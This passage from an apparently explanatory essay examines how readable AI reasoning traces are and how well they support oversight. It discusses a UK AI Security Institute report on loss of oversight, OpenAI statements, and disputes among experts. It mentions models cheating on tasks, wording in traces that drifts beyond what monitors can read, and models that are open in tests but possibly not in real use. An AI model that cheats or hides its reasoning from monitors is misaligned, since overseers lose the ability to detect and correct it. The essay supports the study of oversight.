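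Nobody has a set of correct translations to train a translator on, either. A developer could instead train a second model to predict what the first does next from its reasoning. The second model might learn that "vantage" often comes before cheating, which would help a monitor, without learning what the word means. It would also need new training for each generation, since training on o3's vocabulary would have done little to prepare it for the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning.

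### What 25 experts expected in May 2026

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems and what could prevent it. It drew on published research, the institute's own analysis, and interviews with a wider group of 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It considered five sources of evidence: reasoning traces, models' behaviour, their internal activity, their memory, and training that makes them more honest.

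The report describes more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken and rates them for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Taylor and colleagues made these ratings themselves, drawing on the interviews, so the ratings don't show how many of the 25 interviewees expect traces to become harder to read.

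Taylor and colleagues call the reasoning trace the most informative signal monitors currently have, and say it is under significant pressure. They expect many of the properties that oversight relies on, including reasoning in human-readable text, to weaken as developers scale up training, give models more autonomy and adopt new designs. Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest about their own conduct could become central to oversight as models have less need to write down their reasoning. A model that stops writing down its reasoning poses a different problem from one whose wording drifts, because any text it still produces could be in plain English.

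The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how much readability matters:

- Whether developers will switch to models that reason entirely in their internal states. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the findings, warns that this would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. The wording of traces would then hardly matter.
- How far models will use concepts that people don't share, and what effect this will have. This is the closest the listed disagreements come to repurposed words, since a trace could be grammatical and still turn on an idea that its reader lacks.
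- Whether monitoring a model's actions, with the power to block or undo them, is enough to prevent harm. If it is, unreadable traces are a smaller loss.
- Whether models trained to be open about their reasoning in tests will stay open in real use.

Experts were less pessimistic overall than the list of problems suggests. UK AISI says existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but some loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties. Taylor, giving a personal view, called current oversight "pretty decent" and thought people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad, from either its trace or its own admission. The test results that Taylor and colleagues published in December were less reassuring.

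### Pachocki on relying less on traces

Jakub Pachocki has access that few of these experts share. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring traces was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons, none of which was odd wording.

This is a change of emphasis. The 2025 position paper, which Pachocki and Korbak co-wrote, listed drift from readable text first among the ways monitoring could fail. Korbak's later explanation of Astra's lower monitorability also did not involve wording, nor did the two measures in OpenAI's November study. The change could mean that OpenAI has brought the wording of its traces under control, or only that other problems have become more pressing. Pachocki's main point is credible, since a company has little to gain by admitting that one of its chief safety tools is weakening, but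 his statement is not evidence that drift has stopped.

Pachocki also values the fact that outcome rewards do not depend on the trace, which is the feature of training that worries Schoen. It means a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in the trace, but also that the wording can drift. OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect them from pressure to look acceptable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on them. A developer who rewards plain English to prevent drift gives up a little of the protection that Pachocki wants to keep. Pachocki hopes to improve matters by studying how different training objectives interact, and by combining traces with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

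### Limits on what the experts can show

People who have read thousands of raw traces can notice patterns that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers knew to count "scoreboard" only because someone had read enough of o3's traces to suspect a pattern. Experts can also point to causes that outsiders would not guess, such as o3's safety stage, which affected its repetitions.

Experts often can't show their evidence. Schoen managed to secure the release of a small number of o3 traces from before safety training, and apologised for not being able to provide more. The clearest support for Schoen's reading of "Myself" came from a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, and few of those traces are public. Nostalgebraist's impressions come largely from private use of the models. Schoen dismisses them for the same reason that others might doubt Schoen's own impressions. Some of the 25 experts in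 the British study asked not to be named.

The calculation above depends most on how often developers apply training pressure to traces, which is known only inside the companies. Employees may be unable to disclose this or may not know it, as the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. The experts also learn from each other and cite the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations.

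Schoen and nostalgebraist eventually ended their exchange, each saying it was no longer worth the effort. The reply in which nostalgebraist said this also linked to the rerun of Jose's DeepSeek-R1 experiment, which did more to settle their argument about R1 than the exchange had. Outsiders can't run a similar check on o3 because its weights are not public.
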